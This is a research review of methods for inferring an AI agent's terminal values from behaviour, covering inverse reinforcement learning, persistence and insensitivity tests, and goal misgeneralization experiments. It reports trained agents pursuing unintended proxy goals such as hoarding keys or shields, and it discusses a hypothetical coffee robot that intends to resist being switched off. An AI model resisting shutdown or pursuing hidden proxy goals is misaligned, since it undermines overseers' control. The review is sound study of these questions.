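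A wrong assumption about just one feature of the planner can lead to a reward function that fits the observed behaviour but does badly on new tasks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a toy problem with two experts who share a reward function but discount the future differently. For every pair of discount factors they tried, the researchers found a reward function that reproduced the experts' behaviour, so they could not use the fit to detect wrong discount factors. About 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks.

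### Letting the observer choose the environment

If we can assume the agent plans well, experiments can reveal much more. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who may choose the environments in which the agent acts. They first set aside differences between reward functions that never change what an agent should do, such as adding the same amount to the reward for every state or measuring reward in cents instead of dollars. They want to eliminate the ambiguity that remains because the observer hasn't yet run the right experiment.

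In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. The agent may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, *y*, and pass through it whenever a shortest path to *x* goes that way. Moving the walls reveals that *y* is rewarding too. In another maze, where *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, the agent goes to *y* instead. These choices begin to show how much *y* is worth compared with *x*.

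Their general method assumes an experimenter who can decide which state every action leads to. The agent receives a state's reward for every step it spends there. The experimenter first takes pairs of states, places the agent in one, and lets it either stay there for ever or move to the other. Repeating this with the states the agent chooses finds the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst. The experimenter then places each remaining state on the scale between them by offering the agent a gamble.

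Suppose the open chest turns out to be the best state and S the worst. An agent holding the key can either keep it forever or take a gamble that puts the agent permanently at the chest with probability *p* and permanently at S otherwise. If the agent values having the key no more than being at S, it will take the gamble however small *p* is. If a step with the key is worth half as much as a step at the chest, counting S as zero, the agent will refuse whenever *p* is below one half. The experimenter can find the value of *p* at which the agent switches by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

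This works because the key no longer leads to the chest or anything else, so whatever the agent would give up to keep it must reflect the key's terminal value. The method is also quick, because one experiment can test many states at once. With 100 states, it takes about seven rounds to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven more to place the others to within a hundredth of the scale.

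Amin and Singh admit that nobody has this much control in practice, so they also tried an experimenter who could only add walls to a 10 by 10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With only one maze, even the best of the many variants they tried gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 points on its worst square. They got better estimates by choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

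Under different assumptions, two environments can be enough. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers agents that usually take better actions but choose with some randomness. The randomness helps because how often an agent takes its second choice shows how much worse it considers that choice than its first. If two such agents have the same reward function but act in suitably different environments, or discount the future differently, their policies determine the reward function up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition that the two environments must meet.

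These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because they take the planner as given, which Armstrong and Mindermann do not. Amin and Singh also let the reward depend only on the state, so a state gives the same reward however the agent got there. The shaped reward breaks this rule, since it gives 4.5 for reaching the key from S and −0.5 for staying with it. If we allowed such rewards, changing where actions lead could not distinguish the shaped agent from the one that wants only the chest, unless the discount factor also changed.

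The hardest assumption to defend for a trained network is that it acts optimally in every environment the experimenter invents. Arghal and colleagues think that agents built on language models are unlikely to do this, to see everything relevant, or to generalise perfectly. If every key in a network's training opened a chest, the network has had no practice with keys that open nothing. Its first moves in a world with such keys could come from habit or confusion as easily as from its values.

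### What the agent believes about a new setting

An agent that plans perfectly can also surprise us, because it plans with its own world model. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far an observer can predict an agent's choices in a setting where it has never been observed. They assume, in the observer's favour, that the agent maximises expected utility, that the observer can measure that utility, and that the agent's world model gives the right probabilities for everything that happens in the training environment. Even so, several world models may fit the training environment equally well and lead to different actions elsewhere.

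Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. All of them do well on A, and half do well on B. Developers now want to use the system for people who take a second drug, which puts everyone's blood pressure at that level. Nobody has observed how the other 60% would respond to either treatment at their new blood pressure. According to one world model that fits the training data perfectly, A would work for 80% of patients and B for 20%. According to another, A would work for 40% and B for 80%. We can't tell which treatment the system will choose, although we know exactly what it is trying to achieve.

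Bellot and colleagues calculate how wide the uncertainty is. At the new blood pressure, A must work for at least the 40% already seen to do well on it, and could work for everyone. B must work for between 20% and 80%. The system could therefore estimate A's advantage over B at anything from −40 to +80 percentage points. In their illustration, this range widens to −55 to +88 points if the system's world model may also be slightly wrong about the training environment. If the observer and the system know that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, no choice can be ruled out.

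Prediction is harder when the observer doesn't know the agent's utility either, as is usually the case with a trained network. The medical AI might have learned to pursue its own notion of health instead of the marker its developers measured. Bellot and colleagues show that, without any assumption about how the two are related, the observer can infer nothing about what the AI will do in the new setting. If we assume that a good result on the marker is also good by the system's own standard at least 90% of the time, limits reappear at −64 and +82 points, but they are too wide to rule out either treatment in this case. Seeing the agent act competently in several related environments generally narrows them.

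Bellot and colleagues are trying to predict choices, whereas someone looking for terminal values is trying to explain them, but uncertainty about the agent's beliefs hampers both. Suppose an experimenter removes the chest and the agent fetches the key anyway. It may want the key for its own sake, or it may want only the chest and expect to find one round the next corner, as it always did in training. The two tests researchers most often propose are making a means useless (the persistence test) and changing the end it served (the insensitivity test). Both put the agent in a new situation, so both face this problem.

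An experimenter could give the agent time to discover that there are no more chests. But many trained networks can learn this only through further training, which changes the same weights that determine what they pursue. If the agent then stops fetching keys, it may have learned that they are useless, or the training may have removed any liking it had for them.

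## If an agent keeps pursuing something useless, does it value it for itself?

The persistence test makes a means useless and checks whether the agent still pursues it. If an agent still goes to some trouble to fetch the key after we take away the chest, that suggests it wants the key for some reason other than the chest.

Let *k* be how much the agent values having the key for its own sake, and *c* what it gives up to get it. Without the chest, fetching the key is worth *k* − *c*. If the agent fetches the key when *c* is 1 but not when *c* is 3, then *k* is between 1 and 3. If it refuses when *c* is 1, it may still value the key a little.

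The calculation assumes that the agent knows the key is useless and acts on that knowledge. Most of the doubts about the experiments below concern this assumption.

### Surplus keys, surplus shields and a bad guide

The agent that walks to every key comes from a game called Keys and Chests, which Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019 and Langosco and colleagues built. The agent moves through a maze, picking up any key it touches and opening any chest it reaches while holding a key. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless.

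In these mazes the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that training produced this goal partly because keys are more frequent targets than opened chests. The agent was also short of keys in training, so looking for keys and opening chests along the way worked well. It never received a reward for collecting keys, unlike an Atari agent that Marklund and colleagues describe, which stayed at the top of a ladder because it received a learned reward for being there.

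Langosco and colleagues report that the average reward was much lower in the test mazes, but they don't report how many surplus keys the agent took. They also used a discount factor of 0.999, so a detour of 20 steps reduces the value of opening a chest by only 2%. With the discount factor of 0.9 in our example, the same detour would reduce it by 88%.

The game displays the keys the agent is holding in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally, the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these keys while chests remained unopened. An agent that wanted to have keys would gain nothing by this, because it already had them. This behavior makes more sense if the agent is drawn to anything that looks like a key, or if it can't tell the display from the maze.

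Shah and colleagues ran a similar test with shields. Their Monster Gridworld is a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. An apple gives a reward of 1, and being caught by a monster gives −1. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn, so it can't outrun them for long. If the agent has a shield when a monster catches it, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while any monsters remain and on apples afterwards.

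The researchers trained some agents on episodes of only 25 steps, in which there were nearly always monsters left. These agents had little reason to learn that shields stop being useful once the monsters are gone. The researchers then tested them on episodes of 200 steps, in which the agents often destroyed all the monsters early. The agents kept collecting shields, and got fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. But they collected fewer shields than they would have if they had always preferred shields to apples.

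Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, which suggests that the pickups were accidental.

The in-between result for the 25-step agents is hard to interpret because it is an average. For each episode length, Shah and colleagues trained ten agents, dropped the best and the worst, and averaged the results of the other eight over 100 episodes each. Each of the eight may have been somewhat drawn to useless shields, or some may have hoarded shields while others mostly stopped, and the average would look the same either way.

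They designed that game to produce the problem, but they also describe a case that arose unintentionally. An agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. In training it had a partner that visited them in the right order, so following the partner was a good way to find the order. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent kept following it and lost more and more reward, even though its input included its past rewards. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The agent still got round obstacles skilfully, so it had not simply broken down. When the researchers turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck in one place.

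### Asking "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues found a similar result in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt with ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6. In these examples, the computer asks the user for the value of each unknown so that it can calculate the answer.

All ten examples had two unknowns. The researchers then tested the model on expressions with between zero and three. When there were one or three unknowns, it generally asked for the values it needed and then answered. When there were none, it tended to ask a question anyway. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied that 6 was 6, it answered 8. The instructions did cover this case, since the prompt opened by describing a system for expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" that gives the answer once it has all the values.

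The researchers describe the model's goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. The model adjusted the number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, so it was not just copying the examples' pattern of two questions and an answer. But every example began with a question, so the model may have learned the rule that the computer's first reply is always a question, and we have little reason to call following that rule a value. An easy test would be to add a few examples with no unknowns to the prompt. If the pointless questions stopped, the ten original examples had probably just misled the model about the task.

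### How much experience with useless keys does an agent need?

The difference between the 25-step and 100-step agents suggests that persistence depends on what an agent encountered in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied this more systematically in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They compared a true goal, which training rewards, with a proxy goal that the agent might learn instead. In Keys and Chests, the true goal is to open chests, and the proxy goal is to collect keys as well as open chests.

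A maze is called *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Training in such a maze can't discourage an agent that pursues the proxy goal well. A maze is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal does worse on the true goal.

Under these definitions, a persistence test that only removes the chest from the key and chest world takes place in a non-distinguishing world. No policy can earn reward there, so fetching the key is as good as anything else by the true goal. An agent could train in this world forever without any pressure to stop fetching keys. The world becomes distinguishing only if fetching a useless key lowers the agent's return. We could arrange this by leaving the chest in place and adding a second, useless key two steps out of the way. With a discount factor of 0.9, fetching the second key first reduces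 the value of the agent's path from 9 to 9 × 0.9² = 7.29.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can leave an agent pursuing the proxy goal if distinguishing levels are rare enough. Suppose the total reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and 1% of levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy goal could be perfect in the other 99% and get nothing in that 1%, and its average reward would be at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could therefore produce this policy. The theorem does not show that this will happen.

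To test whether this happens, they built their own version of Keys and Chests on a 13 by 13 grid. The mostly non-distinguishing mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the mostly distinguishing ones had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from zero to 10%, including one in 100,000, and also trained some agents only on distinguishing mazes. They tested every agent on mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests.

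With standard training, agents did badly on the test mazes unless at least about 10% of their training mazes were distinguishing. The agents that did badly still scored well on the proxy goal, so they could still navigate. The necessary share varied between games. In a game where a mouse had to find cheese rather than a dish, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in a platform game where the agent had to reach a coin.

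These results weaken the idea that an agent will stop hoarding keys once it has encountered a few useless ones. An agent trained with 1% distinguishing mazes had repeatedly encountered surplus keys, and fetching them had reduced its reward. But those losses were small relative to its total reward, so they had little influence on what it learned.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a training method that finds the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, a shortfall they call *regret*, and uses those levels more often. An agent that hoards keys has high regret in mazes with many keys and few chests, so the method should train it on more of those mazes. The researchers prove that if this training comes close enough to its ideal, the agent will do nearly as well as possible on any mix of the levels.

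In practice, the training program has to estimate the best possible score for each maze. When the researchers used the highest score any agent had reached in that maze, the estimates were often too low. Agents rarely get a high score by luck in mazes with only three chests, so hoarding there looked like only a small failure. With these estimates, the researchers' more flexible training method did worse than standard training. When they gave it the exact best score for each maze, the method prevented hoarding even when only one maze in 100,000 was distinguishing to begin with.

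Agents with the same network design can therefore end up hoarding keys or not, depending on how much hoarding reduced their reward in training. This makes it less likely that the design or the game causes persistence by itself. But it doesn't show what is different inside the agents that stop.

### A key with no door

On grids where Arghal and colleagues had removed the door, making the key useless, the language model GPT-OSS-20B still fetched the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. The model was presumably trained on a lot of text about keys, so a gap in its experience of mazes would not by itself explain this behaviour.

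Both figures need a baseline. The model will sometimes cross the key's square for other reasons, and the researchers did not run the same grids without the key to find out how often. Perhaps half of all wrong moves would bring the model closer to any given square, so we should compare the 75% with something like 50%. There were also few wrong moves. On average, 97.2% of the moves in a run were optimal, and no run lasted more than 30 moves, so the 100 runs contained at most 84 wrong moves and probably far fewer. Accuracy varied a lot between runs, which suggests that a few runs contained most of the mistakes.

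The grids with two equally short paths to the goal provide better evidence, because the researchers also ran them without the key. Over 100 pairs of runs, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of the runs that had one. If it had chosen between the paths at random, it would have picked up the key about half the time. A result this lopsided would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the key does seem to attract the model.

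The other results from these grids are less clear. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the key lowers the model's success, but a difference of about four runs in a hundred could easily be chance. They also found that the squares the model visited with and without the key overlapped by only about two thirds on average. But the model's choices are partly random, so two runs without a key would also differ, and we would need to know by how much.

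The low reasoning setting may also have affected the results. The researchers chose it because otherwise the model didn't finish reasoning on the larger and more crowded grids. A model that reasoned for longer might notice more often that there was no door.

### Other reasons for persisting

How much persistence tells us depends on how often an agent that doesn't value keys for themselves would take a useless one anyway. Suppose we begin by thinking it equally likely that an agent values keys for themselves and that it does not. Suppose also that an agent that values them would take a useless key 90% of the time, while one that doesn't would take it 30% of the time out of habit or confusion. If we see the agent take the key, the probability that it values keys for themselves rises to

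0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

If better controls reduced the 30% to 3%, the probability that the agent values the key for itself would rise to 0.9 / 0.93, or about 97%. Repeating the same test helps much less, because a habit or misunderstanding that sent the agent to the key once will probably do so again.

**The agent never learned when the key is useful.** This is a serious problem for the original Keys and Chests result, because every key in training was useful. It also affects the shield experiment and the agent with the bad guide. The control is to train agents on cases where pursuing the object is useless and reduces their reward. Shah and colleagues did this for shields, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues did it for keys. In both cases, agents with enough of this training stopped pursuing the object when it was useless. But the training may also have removed a liking for the object, so we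 can't use this control to determine whether the original agents had one. It would be much stronger evidence that an agent values the object for itself if it kept hoarding after training in which hoarding had often greatly reduced its reward.

Because GPT-OSS-20B is a language model, we could also show it the grid in a separate conversation and ask whether it needs the key to reach the goal. If it reliably answered no but still fetched the key, ignorance would be a poor explanation for the behaviour. The model's perfect record on grids with a door shows that it can use a key when it needs one, but it may still fail to recognise when a key is unnecessary.

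**The agent may be acting from habit.** Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues and Abdel Sadek and colleagues all varied the layout from episode to episode, which rules out a memorised series of turns but not a more general habit of heading for any key in sight. An experimenter could test for that habit by putting the useless key where the agent can reach it only by doing something it learned for another purpose, such as pushing a block aside. An agent that worked out how to get the key would be doing more than repeating a response. None of these experiments required the agent to do this.

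**It misperceives the situation.** The agent that chased the keys in its own inventory display clearly misperceived what they were. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their agents separate inputs for the keys in the maze and the keys they were holding. Their agents still did badly when distinguishing mazes were rare, so confusion over the display can't be the whole explanation for hoarding. In Monster Gridworld, the agents trained on longer episodes received the same kind of input as the others and stopped collecting shields, so the input must show clearly enough that the monsters are gone. The 25-step agents may still not have learned to use that information. The probes of GPT-OSS-20B suggest that it represents walls imprecisely, but the researchers used them only on grids without keys, so we don't know whether the model registered that nothing was blocking its way.

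An agent may pursue something useless only because the detour has no downside. The agent with the bad guide is the best evidence against this explanation, because following the guide directly reduced its reward. The shield collectors missed out on apples. Keys and Chests is weaker evidence because of its discount factor. On the grids with two equally short paths, getting the useless key took no extra steps, so the model's choice shows only how it broke a tie. On the grids with no door, a detour broke the instruction to use as few steps as possible, which is a disadvantage to the model only if it gives that instruction some weight.

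**The object has another use.** Someone who keeps a spare house key doesn't value keys for their own sake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that in a maze with three chests, collecting three keys on one trip can be quicker than fetching a new one for each chest. Only keys beyond the third are surplus. One way to check for hidden uses is to train an agent in the test setting and see what it does with the object. In Monster Gridworld, the agents trained on 200-step episodes provide this check, and they didn't collect shields once the monsters were gone. For the language model's grids, the researchers could calculate the shortest path directly, and without a door the key could not shorten it.

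**The prompt suggests that the key matters.** This explanation applies only to language models, and is a strong one for GPT-OSS-20B. In their prompt, Arghal and colleagues explained how keys and doors work, stressed that the model "must pick up the key" before it could open a door, and included an example grid containing both. A model that read this and then saw a key but no door might reasonably suspect that the key was part of the task. Comparing the same grid with and without the key can't rule this out, because the prompt may be why the key attracts the model.

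A better control would describe the key in a single neutral line, or replace it with an object not associated with progress in games, such as a spoon. If the model went out of its way for a barely mentioned key but ignored a spoon with the same description, that would support the researchers' suggestion that it learned to associate keys with progress. If it fetched a spoon whenever the prompt emphasised spoons, that would be better evidence of how it interprets instructions than of what it values.

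### When persistence is good evidence

None of these experiments excludes all six explanations. Persisting most clearly harmed the agent with the bad guide, but its training had taught it that its partner was reliable. The shield experiment has the best controls, which show that shields had no hidden use, that collecting them left agents with fewer apples, and that agents with more relevant experience stopped collecting them. But its agents persisted only when their training had given them little chance to learn that shields stop being useful.

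Persistence shows that the agent's pursuit of the means doesn't fully depend on the means being useful at that moment. Whatever the agent values, we can then predict that it will waste effort on keys in a world with few chests. Persistence also counts against a simple picture in which the agent works out at each step what will lead to a chest and does that.

An agent that keeps fetching keys after they stop leading to chests doesn't necessarily value keys for themselves. It may still be using a cached value, learned when keys did lead to chests. It would then keep fetching them even when this left it worse off, although it had come to rate them highly only because of the chests.

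An agent that stops pursuing the key is somewhat easier to interpret, provided it knows the key is useless and can still reach it. If it gives up the key when pursuing it has even a small downside, it can't place much value on having a useless key. But it might still want working keys for their own sake, and the persistence test can't distinguish that from wanting them as a means.

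## If an agent ignores changes in the end, does it value the means for itself?

Suppose one agent wants working keys for their own sake, and another wants the key only for the prize in the chest. Both will leave the key alone if there is no chest to open. We can tell them apart by removing the prize but leaving the chest. The key still opens the chest, so the first agent should keep fetching it, but the second no longer has a reason to.

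This is one form of the insensitivity test, in which an experimenter changes an end, or the link between a means and an end, and checks whether the agent pursues the means any differently. An agent that wants the key only because it leads to the prize should stop pursuing the key when the prize becomes worthless, when it can get the prize without the key, or when the key stops leading to the prize. Smaller changes should have smaller effects. If the prize drops from 10 to 5, going for the key is worth 4.5 from the start instead of 9, so an agent that wants only the prize should give up at most half as much to get the key.

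In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food while giving them another food for free. They then made some rats averse to the food they had earned and others averse to the free food. When pressing no longer produced any food, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the others.

Withholding the food during the test was important because the rats could otherwise have learned from each unpleasant mouthful to press less. With no food to taste, they had to connect the lever with a food they had come to dislike elsewhere.

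According to the review *Predictive representations* (2024), rats trained to press a lever for a reward tend to press less when the reward loses its value if their training was moderate, but keep pressing if it was extensive. Psychologists call the extensively trained rats' pressing a habit, and don't conclude that the rats value pressing levers for its own sake.

### Three agents that fetch the same key

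An agent's response to these changes also depends on what it has stored. Suppose three agents have learned to go from S to K to C, where the only reward is 10 for opening the chest. Each agent can stay at S instead, and goes for the key only if it estimates that going is worth more than 1.

The *caching agent* stores a value for each action. The value is 9 for going to the key from S and 10 for opening the chest from K, and the agent keeps no record of where these numbers came from.

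The *successor agent* stores how often it expects to visit each state in future, with later visits counting for less. This forecast is called the *successor representation*. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines the entry for a starting state *s* and a future state *s′* as

M(*s*, *s′*) = E[ I(*s*₀ = *s′*) + γ I(*s*₁ = *s′*) + γ² I(*s*₂ = *s′*) + … ]

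where *s*₀ is the starting state, *s*₁ the next one and so on, and I is 1 if the agent is in *s′* at that step and 0 if it isn't. The forecast assumes that the agent keeps to its present policy. In our example the next reward counts in full, so we start counting one step later. Going to the key from S then gives one visit to K and 0.9 of a visit to C. The agent separately stores a reward of 0 for K and 10 for C. It multiplies the visits by the rewards and adds them up: 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

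The *planner* has a world model that covers one step at a time. Going to the key leads to K, using the key there opens the chest, and opening the chest yields 10. The planner works out the value of 9 only when it has to choose.

All three agents fetch the key. We now empty the chest, put each agent at K, and let it open the chest until it learns that nothing is inside. Then we return the agent to S, which it has not visited since we emptied the chest.

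The caching agent has lowered its value for opening the chest to 0. But it updates its value for going to the key only when it makes that trip, so that value is still 9 and it fetches the key. Once at K, it has no reason to open the chest. The successor agent has changed the reward for C to 0, so it now estimates 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 for going to the key and stays at S. The planner also gets 0 and stays.

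Suppose we had instead left the prize in the chest and changed the lock. Each agent tries the key at K and learns that it no longer works. The caching agent's value for going to the key is still 9. The successor agent has learned that K doesn't lead to C, but its forecast from S still includes 0.9 of a visit to C. It multiplies this by the prize of 10, gets 9 and goes to the key. Only the planner recombines the two steps and finds that going to the key no longer leads to C.

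| Agent | What it has stored about going to the key from S | Chest emptied | Lock changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caching agent | A value of 9 | Fetches the key | Fetches the key |
| Successor agent | One visit to K, 0.9 of a visit to C | Stays at S | Fetches the key |
| Planner | It leads to K | Stays at S | Stays at S |

The successor agent wants the key only as a means, since its own record gives the key a reward of 0. An experimenter who only emptied the chest would conclude this, but one who only changed the lock might conclude that the agent wants the key for itself. The agent still fetches the key after the lock changes because its forecast is out of date.

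A change in rewards can mislead the successor agent too. Suppose the key can also open a small box beside the chest, but works only once. The box holds a prize of 1, so the agent has always chosen the chest, and its forecast from S includes no visits to the box. If we raise the prize in the box to 20 and let each agent discover this at K, the planner will value going to the key at 0.9 × 20 = 18, but the successor agent will still value it at 9. If we then offer each agent 12 to stay at S, the planner will go for the key and the successor agent will take the 12.

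### People respond more to changed rewards than to changed links

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people make these mistakes. In the first experiment, 58 participants played 20 short games. In each game they learned two sequences of three pictures, one of which ended in a larger reward. They then saw only the second and third pictures of each sequence. In some games the researchers had swapped the two rewards, and in others they had swapped which second picture led to which third picture. Either change made the other starting picture the better one. The participants then said which starting picture they preferred, without having seen either since the change.

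Participants' preferences shifted more when the rewards had changed than when the links had. A pure planner would have adjusted equally well to both changes, and a pure caching agent would have adjusted to neither. But the participants weren't pure successor agents either, because their preferences still shifted more when the links had changed than when nothing had. They also took longer to answer after the links had changed. A mixture of the successor agent and the planner fitted the results best, and the extra time may mean that people were planning when their stored forecasts were wrong.

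Another possible explanation is that people are planners who learn new links more slowly than new rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, a follow-up study, simulates a planner that moves 90% of the way towards a new reward at each observation but only 30% of the way towards a new link. In our example, one look at the empty chest would reduce this planner's estimate of the prize from 10 to 1 and its value for going to the key from 9 to 0.9, so it would stay at S. If the lock failed once instead, the value of going to the key would fall only to 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, and the planner would still fetch the key. It would stop only after seven failures. An experimenter who allowed only a few observations could easily mistake it for a successor agent.

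The second experiment by Momennejad and colleagues makes this explanation less likely. They analysed the choices of 88 people who moved through the rooms of a castle to collect rewards. Besides changing rewards and links, they included a condition like the box beside the chest, in which a new reward changed the best choice in a later room. A planner that was slow only with links should have handled this condition well. But people changed their first choice about as rarely as when links changed, and less often than when rewards changed in a way that a successor agent could follow.

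It's implausible that the participants came to value the first room for itself whenever they failed to change their route. The same person, wanting the same rewards, adjusted to one kind of change better than another. An experimenter testing an unfamiliar agent should therefore try several kinds of change and give more weight to the ones the agent adjusts to. If the agent drops the key when the chest is empty, it can't value the key much for itself, even if changing the lock doesn't affect its behavior.

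### Guaranteeing an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal definition of intention: an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good were it guaranteed to produce that outcome. Alice, for example, waters her plants. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were going to get the money anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

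In symbols, let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative and Y a set of outcomes. Leaving aside a refinement for outcomes that depend on chance, the agent intends the outcomes in Y if there is an alternative for which

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with the outcomes in Y fixed as π would have made them)

and no smaller part of Y would be enough. The last condition keeps out side effects, such as the destruction of the car, that make no difference to the comparison.

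Ward and colleagues apply the definition to a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. It has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. If it were guaranteed to have the beans, a plan that skipped the trip for them would be just as good. If it were guaranteed to stay switched on, it would not need to resist, and if the coffee were certain to arrive, it would not need to do anything. The robot therefore intends to have the beans, to stay switched on and for the coffee to arrive. This fits the ordinary idea that someone who intends an end also intends the steps they believe necessary for it.

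It also follows that the definition doesn't separate means from ends. The agent in our example intends to open the chest, but it also intends to have the key, because it could skip the trip to K if someone handed it the key. We can separate means and ends by guaranteeing one and checking whether the agent still pursues the other. For example, we can tell that a robot wants beans for the sake of coffee if it still makes coffee when it already has beans, but leaves the beans alone when it already has coffee.

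Now suppose the chest opens by itself at the usual time. An agent rewarded only for the chest gains nothing by fetching the key, so it should stop fetching it. An agent that gets 4.5 for the key and 5 for the chest still gains 4.5 by fetching the key, so it should continue if the penalty for the trip is smaller than that. Guaranteeing the key instead would not distinguish the two agents, because both would still go on to the chest.

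We can repeat this further along a chain. If the agent wants the chest's prize only to buy food, it should lose interest in the chest once its food is guaranteed. A terminal value would then be something the agent keeps pursuing whatever else we guarantee. But we can only guarantee things we have thought of. An experiment could therefore show that the chest is a means to food, but it couldn't prove that food is not a means to something else.

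The agent must also trust the guarantee. If it thinks the chest will open by itself with probability *p*, fetching the key as a precaution is worth (1 − *p*) × 9. If the trip subtracts 1 from that value, the agent will still go unless *p* is at least 8/9, or about 89%. An agent that cares only about the chest may therefore fetch a key that it believes it probably won't need.

### From behaviour to intention

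Applying the definition directly requires the agent's utility function and its beliefs about what causes what. We can't simply read either of these off a trained network, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which doesn't require the experimenter to know what the agent wants. They treat the agent as a mapping from environments to policies. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if fixing that outcome changes its policy and, as before, no smaller set of outcomes is enough.

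They prove that the two versions agree under two conditions. The agent must choose the best policy for its utility function in every altered environment, and it must follow its original policy only if that policy is strictly better than the alternative. Without the second condition, an agent might fetch the key out of indifference even when the chest would open anyway, and we would wrongly conclude that it never intended to open the chest. As before, a small penalty for the trip prevents this.

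The first condition is harder to meet. If the caching agent hasn't experienced the new arrangement from S, it will keep fetching the key even when the chest opens by itself, and the behavioural version then implies that it never intended to open the chest. The successor agent will do the same, because the guarantee changes what leads to what. The behavioural version can also make the opposite mistake. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it may attribute intentions to any system that changes its behaviour, so an agent that merely became confused on seeing an open chest could seem to have intended to open it.

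### A coin and a chatbot

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural version to CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin. In the usual training levels, the coin is always at the far right. Langosco and colleagues had found that an agent trained on these levels kept running to the right when they put the coin directly in front of it. The agent kept to its route even when it was guaranteed the coin, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many different places stopped heading for the end of the level when a coin was in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin and had run to the end only to reach it.

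The second agent clearly dropped the means once the end was guaranteed. It is less clear what the first agent wanted. It may have valued reaching the end of the level, or it may just have learned to run right. Ward and colleagues tested only one outcome, and they accept that they have shown only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first agent's route.

They then tried the method on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They told it to make the user say "banana" once. When a user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user mentioned a banana in the question, it agreed that this was a good choice and stopped hinting. If the user mentioned an apple instead, it said something polite about apples and went back to hinting. GPT-4 therefore intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

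In another version, they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then "banana", which shows that it could work through the steps in order. To show that "monkey" was only a means, they would also have needed to test whether GPT-4 stopped trying to get the user to say "monkey" if the user said "banana" straight away. They don't report that test.

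These results come from individual conversations with a model from several years ago, not from success rates over many runs. Ward and colleagues also had to assume that a response with a different meaning reflected a different policy. One conversation shows how that assumption can fail. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making something dangerous, and it did. When the user named the dangerous thing and claimed to know how to make it already, GPT-4 refused. If we read the user's claim as guaranteeing that they would have the knowledge, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to provide that knowledge.

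Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the purpose of the instructions until the user stated it. They compare this with a man who sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have recognised the purpose all along, but the new wording led it to give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In that case, they think, it may have intended to inform the user.

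Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. A control could name the dangerous thing without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the name would explain the refusal, and we couldn't use the test to judge whether GPT-4 had valued the user having the knowledge. Most guarantees given in words will need similar controls, because a language model can respond to any part of a sentence.

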